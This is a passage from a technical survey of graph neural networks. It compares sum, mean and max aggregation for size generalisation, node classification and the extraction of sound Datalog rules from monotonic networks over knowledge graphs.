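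The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will get that close. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, so the experiments used L1 regularisation, and training did find such solutions. The infection network was also trained with L1 regularisation, which may have contributed to its failure on the immune node. A preference for small or few weights helps if the simplest solution that fits the training data is also correct for larger inputs. Nerem and colleagues proved that this holds for min aggregation with well-chosen training graphs.

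Later work extends these guarantees to other algorithms. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives general conditions under which a network can learn an algorithm from small examples and approximate it on inputs of any size. These conditions cover shortest paths, minimum spanning trees (the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes) and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit). *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves related results for Bellman–Ford and two standard ways of searching a graph, using training sets built from the algorithms' instructions.

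### Neighbourhoods missing from the training data

Without such a guarantee, a network may answer correctly on every small graph and arbitrarily on large ones. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, trace this problem to local structures that occur only in the larger graphs. They describe a node's surroundings by its d-pattern, which corresponds to the node's label after d rounds of the Weisfeiler–Lehman test. If all nodes have the same feature, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours.

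A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. With two further layers and enough width, a sum network can produce any chosen output for each of a finite list of patterns. Suppose the task is to count edges. A network can output each node's degree and add up the results, which gives twice the number of edges in any graph. Another network could output the degree for nodes with up to 20 neighbours and an arbitrary number for nodes with more. If no training graph has a node with more than 20 neighbours, both networks fit the data perfectly. Yehudai and colleagues prove that solutions that fit the training data but fail on the test graphs exist for every graph-level regression task that such networks can solve, whenever each test graph contains a pattern missing from the training data.

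To see whether training finds bad solutions in practice, the researchers labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed random network and trained a second network to reproduce those labels. Both networks used sums throughout, so a correct solution existed for every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3. The error grew when the test graphs had up to 150 nodes and the same edge probability, which raised the average number of neighbours from about 15 to 45. When the researchers lowered the probability in larger graphs to keep the average at its training level, the networks generalised much better. Among test graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which again gives about 15 neighbours. Neighbourhood size therefore mattered more than graph size.

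Yehudai and colleagues' argument suggests that there should be fewer new patterns with max than with sum, although they didn't compare aggregators. Suppose there are two kinds of neighbour, each with its own channel, like the green and red neighbours earlier. The table shows how many different results each aggregator can produce for a node with at least one neighbour.

| Aggregator | Up to 10 neighbours | Up to 100 neighbours |
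|---|---:|---:|
| Sum | 65 | 5,150 |
| Mean | 33 | 3,045 |
| Max | 3 | 3 |

Max can produce only three results, "first kind", "second kind" and "both", and all three already occur in small neighbourhoods. Mean produces many new values on larger neighbourhoods, but they all lie between values seen in training. Many of the new sums fall outside the training range. In the infection task, an immune person with ten sick contacts is a new pattern under sum, but under max looks the same as one with a single sick contact, apart from the random features.

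On real data, the link between local structure and accuracy is weaker. Yehudai and colleagues trained sum networks on the smaller half of the graphs in each of seven datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. The overlap column below measures how similar the local patterns of small and large graphs are, from 0 (no shared patterns) to 1 (identical distributions).

| Dataset | Overlap | Accuracy on small graphs (%) | Accuracy on large graphs (%) |
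|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deezer (social network) | 0 | 56.5 | 41.1 |
| Twitch (social network) | 0 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| IMDB-BINARY (actors) | 0.01 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| PROTEINS | 0.52 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| NCI1 (compounds) | 0.84 | 75.5 | 65.9 |
| NCI109 (compounds) | 0.84 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.85 | 71.1 | 76.3 |

Accuracy fell on all three social datasets, as expected from the theory. But it also fell by more than nine points on the two sets of compounds, where most patterns overlap, and rose on D&D, where the overlap is about the same. The labels may depend on size in ways that local patterns don't capture.

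Training the network on large graphs helped even without labels. The network was first trained to predict, for nodes in both small and large graphs, how many nodes of each kind lie at each distance from the node within its neighbourhood. This raised average accuracy on the large graphs from 63.5 to 67.5 percent.

*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) connects this work with that of Xu and colleagues. Either the test graphs must resemble the training graphs locally, or the network's design must restrict it enough to extrapolate without that resemblance. Choosing a suitable aggregator is one such restriction.

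### Limits of matching the aggregator to the task

A network can still succeed with a mismatched aggregator. Ko and colleagues also trained networks to decide whether each node lies within three steps of a target. Max is the natural choice because one neighbour within reach is enough, and more make no difference. Yet networks using sum, mean, max and min all had errors of 0.000 on large random graphs. The target is always 0 or 1, so a sum network can succeed by learning to cap its total, as the infection network could have done. In the infection task, a large total could also outweigh a node's immunity, but this task has no counterpart to immunity.

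A matching aggregator isn't always sufficient either. Levin and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 50 nodes to compute a weighted density of the triangles around each node, and tested them on graphs of up to 2,000. This density is a kind of average, so it doesn't change when we copy every node. A message-passing network with suitably scaled sums is provably transferable, but it performed poorly because message passing can't detect triangles in general. For example, it can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. The best results came from a more expressive design that was also transferable.

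Even a network that can express the target and whose output grows correctly with input size may need a lot of training data. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, assume that one rule gives the correct answer at every size, and ask how many training examples of a single size are needed to learn it. They write the rule as a weighted combination of patterns, from simple ones such as the average of a feature to complex interactions between many elements. The number of examples needed depends on how quickly the weights shrink as the patterns become more complex.

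If the weights shrink only as a power of complexity, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of examples N, but the error guaranteed for all larger sizes falls only as a power of log N. For sets with a single feature per element, this guaranteed error can fall as slowly as 1/(log N)². Cutting it to a quarter then requires squaring N, for instance from a thousand examples to a million. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no learning method can do fundamentally better for rules of this kind. If the weights shrink exponentially and fast enough, the error falls almost in proportion to 1/N at every size, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth.

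## Sum, mean and max on 24 node-classification datasets

A designer who knows the task, such as finding shortest paths, can choose an aggregator to match it. With most real data, nobody knows the rule behind the labels, so designers have to choose by experiment. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *When Design Rules Break*, trained networks that differed only in their aggregator on 24 datasets and looked for graph properties that would predict the best aggregator.

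Each dataset is a single graph. The model learns from the classes of some nodes and predicts the classes of others. The graphs include papers linked by citation, researchers linked by co-authorship and products bought together. Five are networks of Facebook friends at American universities, where the task is to predict a person's gender, recorded as one of two values. Training and test nodes belong to the same graph and usually have similar numbers of neighbours, so the experiment measures ordinary accuracy, not how each aggregation responds to a change in neighbourhood size.

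Sharma and Sharma compared GIN, the sum network of Xu and colleagues, with two versions that replace the sum over neighbours with a mean or a max. Every version had two layers and 64 channels, and ran ten times on each dataset with different random seeds. They left out normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, to isolate the effect of the aggregator.

They considered two measures of how a node's class relates to its neighbours' classes. Edge homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Label informativeness is

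LI = I(yᵤ; yᵥ) / H(yᵥ),

where yᵤ and yᵥ are the classes at the two ends of a random edge. H(yᵥ) is the uncertainty about one of these classes, and I(yᵤ; yᵥ) is the part of it that disappears once we know the other. Suppose there are two equally common classes. If every edge joins opposite classes, homophily is 0 but informativeness is 1, because each end reveals the other. If 55 percent of edges join nodes of the same class, as in two of the Facebook graphs, informativeness is only about 0.007. High homophily can also be uninformative. If 90 percent of nodes belong to one class and the edges are random, homophily is 0.82 and informativeness is 0.

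Across all 24 datasets, the gap between sum and mean correlated only weakly with homophily (rank correlation 0.46) and informativeness (0.51). Without the Facebook graphs and three datasets where some or all of the networks failed to learn, the correlation for informativeness rose to 0.885. Sum did better than mean wherever informativeness was 0.4 or more.

### Max against sum

Neither measure was much help in choosing between sum and max. Sharma and Sharma excluded two datasets on which all three versions predicted only the most common class. Of the other 22, sum was the most accurate on 13, max on eight and mean on one. They give accuracies for all three aggregators on 13 datasets:

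| Dataset | Neighbours per node | LI | Sum (%) | Mean (%) | Max (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubMed (citations) | 4.5 | 0.41 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 2.7 | 0.45 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| DBLP (citations) | 5.5 | 0.46 | 84.5 | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Amazon-Computers (purchases) | 35.8 | 0.53 | 82.9 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Cora (citations) | 3.9 | 0.59 | 75.5 | 68.6 | 73.0 |
| Coauthor-CS | 8.9 | 0.65 | 92.5 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
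| Amazon-Photo (purchases) | 31.1 | 0.67 | 89.9 | 33.3 | 89.6 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 14.4 | 0.72 | 96.2 | 76.0 | 96.3 |
| Penn94 (Facebook) | 65.4 | 0.00 | 80.7 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| Reed98 (Facebook) | 38.0 | 0.00 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| Amherst41 (Facebook) | 90.4 | 0.00 | 77.5 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Cornell5 (Facebook) | 80.7 | 0.01 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| JohnsHopkins55 (Facebook) | 70.5 | 0.01 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 75.2 |

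Max stayed within 2.5 points of sum on seven of the eight datasets with high informativeness, all except Amazon-Computers. On those seven, sum averaged 82.4 percent, max 82.0 and mean 61.9. On every Facebook graph, max beat mean, by 3.6 to 8.8 points, and it ranged from 3.6 points below sum to 0.5 above it. Max was the most accurate on four graphs with low informativeness: Minesweeper, Squirrel, Tolokers and Chameleon.

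The correlation between informativeness and sum's lead over max was 0.20 across the 22 datasets, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Sharma and Sharma tested no other measure against this gap. As a rough check of neighbourhood size, the rank correlation between the average number of neighbours and sum's lead is about 0.34 across the 13 datasets in the table, which is also too weak to count as evidence with so few datasets. Max nearly matched sum on Amherst41, where people have 90 friends on average, but collapsed on Amazon-Computers, where products have 36 neighbours.

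Max ignores how many neighbours have a feature, but this reduced accuracy only slightly on most of these graphs, possibly because many features are rare. If a feature marks whether a word occurs in a paper, and one of 30 neighbouring papers contains that word, the sum and the max are both 1, while the mean is 0.033. The sum and max differ only when more than one neighbour contains the word.

Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar explanations. Sharma and Sharma computed no attributions, so it is unknown whether explanations of the max networks would leave out relevant friends, as such explanations did with a sick contact in the infection task.

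### When the networks failed to learn

On Amazon-Computers, mean and max had the same accuracy, 37.3 percent, probably because both versions put nearly every product in the most common class. Graphs of this kind probably don't require the counts that a sum preserves, although Sharma and Sharma suggest that some may. In *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026) aggregated the raw features over one or more hops in advance, without learned weights, and gave the results to an ordinary neural network. Their best version reached 94.0 percent on Amazon-Computers, where means alone did better than sum, mean, max and min together.

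Failed training is a more plausible explanation for max's low score on Amazon-Computers than saturation, where the max loses information because it hardly varies between products. Saturation is possible when products have many neighbours. If 1 percent of products have some feature, a product with 36 independently chosen neighbours has a 30 percent chance of at least one neighbour with it, and with 1,300 products two steps away the chance is almost 100 percent. But products in Amazon-Photo have almost as many neighbours as those in Amazon-Computers, and max scored 89.6 percent on Amazon-Photo.

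Roman-empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, is a similar case. Sum reached 18.8 percent, while mean and max did no better than always predicting the most common class. Sum also failed, although Sharma and Sharma describe this as a dataset that only sum can learn from. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz report 90 to 91 percent for three standard graph neural networks with careful tuning. Their precomputed features reached 78.1 percent with only two hops, so depth isn't the main reason sum failed. Those features keep a word's own vector separate from its neighbours', whereas GIN adds them together before processing them, and this may have hidden what was specific to each word.

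The two studies also disagree about the best aggregator. Sharma and Sharma found that mean was best on one of 22 datasets, but Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz found that it was most often the best single aggregator. In the latter's tests, sum did best on CiteSeer and max did best on Amazon-Ratings, one of the two datasets that Sharma and Sharma excluded. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz also normalised the values inside the network, because aggregated features can differ widely in scale.

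### The scale of the activations

Sum aggregation can produce larger activations (the numbers passed between layers) than mean aggregation. If a node has 36 neighbours whose messages average 0.1, the sum is 3.6, which is 36 times the mean. Even if both contain what the next layer needs, the larger scale of the sum can speed up learning or make it unstable, so differences in accuracy may come from scale instead of information.

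Scale alone can have a large effect. Schneckenreiter and colleagues divided sums by the square root of the number of terms, which in principle keeps different neighbourhoods distinguishable. In a graph convolutional network on the Reddit discussions, with no node features, this raised accuracy from 75.4 to 85.5 percent on the two-class task and from 37.3 to 54.8 percent on the five-class task. They scaled both the neighbourhood aggregation and the readout this way, so the gains come from both.

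To test for such effects, Sharma and Sharma added batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all nodes. The network can then learn a new scale. The table gives sum's lead over mean in percentage points.

| Dataset | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coauthor-CS | 51.9 | 1.9 |
| Amazon-Computers | 45.6 | 6.3 |
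| Amazon-Photo | 56.6 | 14.4 |
| Reed98 (Facebook) | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| Amherst41 (Facebook) | 9.3 | 30.2 |
| Cornell5 (Facebook) | 7.5 | 16.3 |

The three largest gaps shrank by 75 to 96 percent, so most of sum's advantage there came from scale. The test didn't include max, so it can't show whether batch normalisation would have fixed max's poor result on Amazon-Computers. Scale may also help explain why max learned on Coauthor-CS and Amazon-Photo when mean did badly, because max produces much larger values than mean when features are rare.

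The gaps grew on the Facebook graphs. Sharma and Sharma conclude that the structure of the friendships puts mean aggregation at a real disadvantage there. As evidence, they report that sum's lead over mean also grew when they replaced people's features with random noise on three of these graphs. They suggest that mean does badly because these networks are so well connected that repeated averaging makes everyone's vector similar.

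Two results weaken this conclusion. On Amherst41 with batch normalisation, the mean network fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and every run stopped after the first pass through the data, so most of the increase in the gap there came from a network that hardly trained. In a separate test of depth, mean beat sum by 1.7 to 6.8 points on Reed98, Amherst41 and Cornell5 with two layers. The main experiment also used two layers, but sum won on all three datasets. Sharma and Sharma don't explain the conflict.

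Layer normalisation, another common method, affects the choice of aggregator more directly. It rescales each node's vector using the mean and standard deviation of that node's own channels. Suppose a node has ten neighbours and the mean of their messages is (1, 2, 3), so that the sum is (10, 20, 30). Layer normalisation turns both vectors into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Since the sum is the mean times the number of neighbours, applying layer normalisation directly after aggregation removes almost all of the difference between sum and mean. The max is not generally a multiple of the mean, so it remains different. If the network adds the node's own vector before normalising, as GIN does, layer normalisation no longer makes sum and mean nearly identical.

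In *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm*, Tomar and Das (2026) tested this cancellation in attention networks that choose nodes for tasks such as spreading a message through a network. They multiplied each node's vector by a factor that shrinks as its degree grows. Applied before layer normalisation, the factor changed performance by at most 0.6 percent. Applied after, it improved performance by 0.5 to 9.7 percent, depending on the task and graph size. Layer normalisation can therefore remove information about the number of neighbours that the model had before that step.

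### Combining several aggregators

A network can use several aggregators at once. In *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020) proposed PNA, a layer that computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the messages in each channel.

These aggregators complement each other. The messages 0 and 4 have the same mean as 1 and 3 but a different max. Together, the mean and max identify any two messages. If the mean is 2 and the max is 3, the messages must be 1 and 3. Corso and colleagues prove that distinguishing all multisets of n real numbers takes at least n continuous aggregators, so four aggregators can't fully describe a neighbourhood of 300.

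None of the four records how many neighbours there are, so PNA also multiplies each result by degree scalers, which are functions of the number of neighbours d:

S(d, α) = ( log(d + 1) / δ )^α,

where δ is the average of log(d + 1) over the training nodes. PNA uses α = 0, which leaves the result unchanged, α = 1, which amplifies it at nodes with many neighbours, and α = −1, which weakens it there. Four aggregators with three scalers give 12 results for each channel. If every training node had 15 neighbours, δ would be log 16, or about 2.77, and the scalers would be:

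| Neighbours | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.06 | 0.49 |

If the mean message is 0.2 at both nodes, the amplified results are 0.10 and 0.41, while the sums would be 0.6 and 60. The scaler lets the network distinguish the two nodes, but their results differ by a factor of about 4 instead of 100. The difference matters more in deep networks, because multiplying by 300 in each of two layers gives a factor of 90,000, while the logarithmic scaler gives about 4.2.

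Corso and colleagues also compared sum and max in a simpler message-passing network. On the ZINC dataset, where the task is to predict a chemical property of molecules, the average error without edge features was 0.381 for sum and 0.468 for max. PNA's error was 0.413 without scalers and 0.320 with them, so the number of neighbours was useful. On graphs made from CIFAR10 images, max was more accurate than sum (69.7 percent against 65.4). Every node in those graphs has eight edges, so the number of neighbours carries no information, and scalers did not help PNA (70.2 percent with them and 70.5 without).

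In the 24-dataset study, PNA beat the best GIN version for each dataset on nine of the 19 datasets that Sharma and Sharma compared, but scored 0.7 points lower on average. This comparison favours GIN somewhat, because the best of its three versions was used for each dataset. PNA trailed by the most on Cora (15.5 points), CiteSeer (12.1) and PubMed (9.1).

These three citation datasets have only 140, 120 and 60 training nodes. PNA's update function receives 13 vectors, 12 from aggregation and the node's own, so it has many more weights to learn from so few examples. Corso and colleagues saw performance fall when they added too many aggregators, and attributed this to overfitting and harder training. Overfitting is a likely reason for the losses here too, although Sharma and Sharma didn't test it. When they excluded the three citation datasets, they found no significant difference between PNA's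 margins on graphs with high and low informativeness.

PNA ran out of memory on Penn94 and Cornell5, two of the five Facebook graphs. On four of the five, Sharma and Sharma also trained it with at most ten sampled neighbours per node at each hop, and it scored 7.6 to 17.5 points below the best GIN version. This is a poor test of degree scalers, because a person with 300 friends and one with ten both receive ten messages during training.

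### Accuracy by number of neighbours

Average accuracy can hide large differences between nodes with few neighbours and nodes with many. In *Hierarchical Multi-Scale Graph Neural Networks*, Hossen and Sahoo (2026) divided the test nodes of four graphs into three groups by degree. The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network, which uses a sum scaled by the number of neighbours.

| Dataset | Few neighbours (%) | Medium (%) | Many neighbours (%) |
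|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penn94 | 71.4 (under 20) | 82.6 | 90.4 (over 150) |
| Squirrel | 34.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 43.0 | 40.9 | 50.1 (over 24) |
| Tolokers | 81.3 (under 38) | 78.4 | 70.6 (over 470) |

On Penn94, accuracy rises by 19 points from the first group to the last. On Tolokers, a network of crowdsourcing workers, it falls by almost 11 points. Hossen and Sahoo tentatively attribute this fall to unusually active users or bots. More neighbours can therefore raise or lower accuracy even with the same aggregator.

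Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, explain why accuracy often rises with the number of neighbours. They show that the probability of mistaking a node's class for another particular class is at most 1/(1 + R), where R is the square of the expected difference between the two classes' scores, divided by the variance of that difference. Averaging over more neighbours tends to reduce the variance. In a simplified network with one layer of mean aggregation, the guaranteed minimum of R for a node with d neighbours is proportional to 1/(1 + 1/d) if all else is equal. This factor is 0.75 for three neighbours and 0.997 for 300. Other things are rarely equal, because the minimum also depends on how well the neighbours' features indicate the correct class.

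This argument doesn't apply directly to max, because independent noise shrinks in the mean as neighbours are added but slowly raises the maximum, as with the normal draws described earlier. When messages are noisy, more neighbours might therefore improve max's accuracy less, or reduce it. Max could still do well if one clear message is enough to determine the class.

Neither study compares sum, mean and max by degree. Hossen and Sahoo's other networks use different ways of filtering information over a graph, while Subramonian and colleagues cover averages, scaled sums and attention. Penn94 would suit this comparison well, because a third of the test nodes in Hossen and Sahoo's data have more than 150 friends and about an eighth have fewer than 20. If the noise argument is right, the 3.5 points by which max trails sum on that graph should come mainly from the people with the most friends.

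## Rules extracted from networks over knowledge graphs

An attribution explains one prediction on one graph, whereas a logical rule can describe a network's behaviour on every graph if the network always follows it. Whether such a rule exists depends partly on the aggregator. Researchers have studied this mainly with knowledge graphs, which store facts about entities such as people, places or words.

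Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, and graph neural networks are a common way to predict the missing facts. Some facts, such as Sick(Bo), describe a single entity, and others, such as Contact(Ann, Bo), relate two. To give these facts to a network, researchers turn each entity into a node. A fact about one entity becomes a node feature, which is 1 if the graph contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A fact about two entities becomes an edge labelled with the relation.

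Datalog is a language of if–then rules for such facts. For example:

Contact(x, y) ∧ Sick(y) → Infected(x)

The variables x and y stand for any entities, and ∧ means "and". The rule's body comes before the arrow and its head comes after. If the graph contains Contact(Ann, Bo) and Sick(Bo), the rule gives Infected(Ann).

A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network predicts every fact that follows from the rule. A sound rule can be false in the real world. It then reveals a mistake that the network makes wherever the rule's body holds. A set of rules is equivalent to a network if applying the rules once to any graph gives exactly the network's predictions.

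### How healthy contacts can overturn a rule

Suppose that nobody is immune, and that a one-layer network has one channel for sick contacts and one for healthy contacts. After aggregation, it multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −0.1, adds the results, and predicts an infection if the score is at least 0.5. These are the scores of a person with one sick contact:

| Healthy contacts | Sum | Mean | Max |
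|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| 100 | −9.0 | −0.09 | 0.9 |

Under sum, the sixth healthy contact overturns the prediction, although the rule's body still holds. This is the reverse of the infection experiment, where many sick contacts outweighed one person's immunity. Requiring more sick contacts in the body doesn't prevent this. Even if a rule required a thousand, 9,996 healthy contacts would bring the sum below the threshold.

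Under max, healthy contacts subtract 0.1 in total, however many there are. Anyone with a sick contact therefore scores at least 0.9, and the rule is sound. But max doesn't make every rule sound. If the second weight were −0.6, a single healthy contact would lower the score to 0.4.

### Networks without negative weights

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues remove this problem by ruling out negative weights. Their 2023 paper, *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, covers networks with layers of the form

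h′ᵥ = σ( A hᵥ + Σ꜀ B꜀ · Aggregate{ hᵤ : u is a neighbour of v through relation c } + b ),

where A and B꜀ contain weights, b contains constants, and σ is a function such as the rectifier. In a monotonic network, A and B꜀ have no negative entries and σ never decreases. The constants may still be negative, which lets the network require several conditions at once. For example, if two inputs are each 0 or 1, the rectified value of their sum minus 1 is positive only when both are 1.

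With sum or max aggregation, adding facts to the input of a monotonic network cannot lower an output. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) points out that the mean lacks this property even with non-negative weights, because a new neighbour with a small value lowers the average.

Monotonicity makes it possible to check a rule against every graph with a few small tests. For the rule about sick contacts, there are two:

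| Case | Facts in the test graph | Required prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x and y are different people | Contact(a, b), Sick(b) | Infected(a) |
| x and y are the same person | Contact(a, a), Sick(a) | Infected(a) |

If the network passes both tests, the rule is sound, because any graph where the rule's body holds contains a copy of one of the test graphs, and the additional facts can't lower the output. If the network fails either test, the graph from that test is a counterexample.

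### A limit on how many neighbours can matter

A Datalog rule has a fixed number of variables, so it can mention only a fixed number of neighbours. A sum can include any number of neighbours, so Datalog seems unable to express it. To connect the two, Tena Cucala and colleagues use an aggregator called max-k-sum, which adds the k largest messages in each channel, or all of them if there are fewer than k. For the messages 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5, it gives 5 (the max) at k = 1, 9 at k = 3, and 11 (the sum) with no limit on k.

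They prove that in any monotonic network with sum aggregation, max-k-sum with a finite k can replace the sum without changing any prediction on any graph. For the last layer, a sufficient k is

C = ⌈ (β − b) / (w · ε) ⌉,

where β is the smallest whole number that reaches the output threshold after σ, b is the smallest constant in the layer, w is the smallest nonzero weight, and ε is the smallest nonzero value that a neighbour can send. The brackets mean rounding up.

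Suppose a one-layer network has a rectifier, a threshold of 1, a smallest constant of −1 and a smallest nonzero weight of 0.25. Features are 0 or 1, so ε is 1 and C is 2/0.25 = 8. If eight neighbours have the value 1 in a channel with a positive weight, they are enough to reach the threshold by themselves, and a ninth changes nothing. If fewer than eight do, max-8-sum includes them all.

The limit grows with depth because earlier layers may have to produce larger values. In a two-layer network with the same constants and weights, where all hidden values are multiples of 0.25, the calculated limit is 32 for the last layer and 36 for the first, regardless of the size of the graph.

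This argument requires non-negative weights. If some neighbours could subtract from the total, adding more neighbours could bring it back below the threshold and change the prediction. Non-negative weights also prevent contributions from cancelling, a fact used in the proof that only finitely many possible values lie below any given number. A smallest nonzero value therefore exists, and Tena Cucala and colleagues give an algorithm that finds it.

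### Extracting a complete set of rules

The rules that match these networks are tree-like. Starting from x, each relation leads to a new variable, and the tree can be as deep as the network has layers. The number of branches depends on the numbers of relations and channels and on C. A rule can also require two variables to stand for different entities:

Contact(x, y) ∧ Sick(y) ∧ Contact(x, z) ∧ Sick(z) ∧ y ≠ z → Infected(x)

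This rule requires at least two sick contacts. Without y ≠ z, one sick contact would satisfy the whole body.

The extraction procedure computes C for each layer, then lists every tree-like rule within the resulting size limits. It tests each rule on small graphs and keeps those that pass. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that this set of rules is equivalent to the network.

If every layer uses max, the procedure needs no inequality conditions such as y ≠ z. These networks can't count neighbours, which agrees with the earlier results on max and modal logic. The number of winning neighbours in each layer is also limited, as in the point-cloud theorem. Conversely, every set of tree-like rules without such conditions has an equivalent monotonic max network.

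The difference matters if a database lists one person under two names. If both entries are marked as sick, a sum network might count two sick contacts and predict an infection, but no longer predict it after someone merges the entries. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* proves that a monotonic max network never loses a prediction through such a merger, as long as the merged entry keeps all the facts from both.

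Extracting the full set of rules is possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical. For one relation, two features and a branching parameter of 2, Tena Cucala and colleagues' upper bound on the number of possible rule bodies without inequalities rises from 256 at depth one to about 280 trillion at depth two. Later experiments therefore tested only short rules, usually with one or two facts in the body.

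### Ordinary sum networks have no sound rules

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) examined two-layer R-GCNs with sum aggregation, trained without restrictions on their weights. R-GCN is a common architecture with separate weights for each relation.

They call an output channel unbounded if it meets a condition on the weights that lets added facts push its value down without limit. For channel p of a two-layer network, the condition is that some vector y of zeros and ones satisfies

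( B₂ · ReLU(B₁ y) )ₚ < 0,

where ReLU is the rectifier, and B₁ and B₂ are the neighbour weights of the two layers for some choice of relations.

No rule with such a channel's predicate in its head can be sound. If the rule's body holds for a node x in some graph, we can attach one new neighbour to x and attach d nodes with features y to that neighbour. In the first layer, the new neighbour adds up d equal messages, so its vector eventually grows in proportion to d. In the second layer, this vector lowers x's score. If d is large enough, the score falls below the threshold even though the rule's body still holds. The same construction would fail with max aggregation, because d equal messages have the same maximum as one.

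The values of some channels can only rise or stay the same as facts are added, even if the network has negative weights elsewhere. The test on small graphs still works for these channels. In the experiments, almost every channel was either of this kind or unbounded, so the researchers could nearly always determine whether sound rules were possible.

Morris and colleagues trained networks on three standard benchmarks drawn from WordNet (a database of word meanings), Freebase (a collection of general facts) and NELL (facts that a program gathered from web pages). They also used LogInfer, a method that applies known rules to an existing knowledge graph and adds the results. With these datasets, they could check whether a network had learned the rules behind the data. The rules followed four patterns:

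| Pattern | Form |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | R(x, y) → S(x, y) |
| Symmetry | R(x, y) → R(y, x) |
| Cup | R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) ∧ T(w, x) → P(x, y) |
| Hierarchy with exceptions | R(x, y) ∧ ¬S(y, z) → T(x, y) |

The sign ¬ means "not". In the last pattern, R(x, y) leads to T(x, y) unless y has relation S to some entity z.

In the networks trained without restrictions, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset, so these networks had no sound Datalog rules. This was true even on a WordNet dataset where most of the facts to predict followed from simple hierarchy rules and the network was 99.66 percent accurate.

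When the researchers set negative weights to zero after each training step, accuracy on that dataset was 99.67 percent, and 98 percent of the rules used to create the data were sound. On Freebase with symmetry rules, this raised accuracy from 94.0 to 98.1 percent, and 91 percent of the rules were sound.

The restriction hurt performance when the data contained exceptions. Morris and colleagues also tried a milder approach, setting only the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels could no longer decrease. The next table shows the results on WordNet with ordinary hierarchy rules and hierarchy rules with exceptions. The last column counts only the ordinary rules.

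| Restriction during training | Accuracy (%) | Unbounded channels (%) | Ordinary rules that are sound (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.0 | 100 | 0 |
| More than 0% of channels can't fall | 79.5 | 90.9 | 0 |
| More than 25% can't fall | 71.1 | 72.7 | 8 |
| More than 50% can't fall | 69.6 | 45.5 | 30 |
| No negative weights | 66.9 | 0 | 52 |

The mildest restriction was a particularly poor bargain, since it lowered accuracy by 9.5 points without recovering any of the rules.

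Morris and colleagues argue that accuracy is a doubtful measure of what such networks have learned. Their result shows that high accuracy can coexist with a complete lack of sound rules. But soundness is a very strict standard, because a single contrived graph can make a rule unsound. A network may follow a rule on every realistic graph and fail only when a node has thousands of unusual neighbours. The proof also doesn't apply to unrestricted networks with max aggregation, and the researchers didn't test them, so it is unknown how many sound rules such networks would have after training.

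### Predicting links with a scoring function

The networks in the 2024 experiments represented pairs of entities as additional nodes, and could predict a new relation only between entities that already shared a fact. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, removed this limit. In their models, the network computes a vector for each entity, and a scoring function then takes any two vectors and returns a score for each possible relation. One such function, RESCAL, computes

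score(R, x, y) = hₓᵀ M_R hᵧ,

where hₓ and hᵧ are the entities' vectors and M_R is a learned table of weights for relation R. If M_R has no negative entries, raising a value in either vector can't lower the score, so the whole model stays monotonic. Functions based on the distance between two vectors can't be monotonic in this way, because raising a value can move the vectors closer together or further apart.

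The researchers prove that a max network has an equivalent Datalog program with any monotonic scoring function. For sum networks, they prove this only for scoring functions of the same form as RESCAL, with non-negative weights.

The equivalent programs have an important limitation. The conditions on x and those on y can't share a variable, because the network computes each entity's vector separately. Consider a rule for grandparents:

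Parent(x, z) ∧ Parent(z, y) → Grandparent(x, y)

For a monotonic max network, this can be sound only if a more general rule without the shared z is also sound, such as

Parent(x, z) ∧ Parent(w, y) → Grandparent(x, y).

Under this second rule, every parent would be a grandparent of everyone who has a parent.

The experiments compared unrestricted models with monotonic ones for both aggregators and four scoring functions. The table gives accuracies in percent with RESCAL.

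| Dataset | Max, unrestricted | Max, monotonic | Sum, unrestricted | Sum, monotonic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
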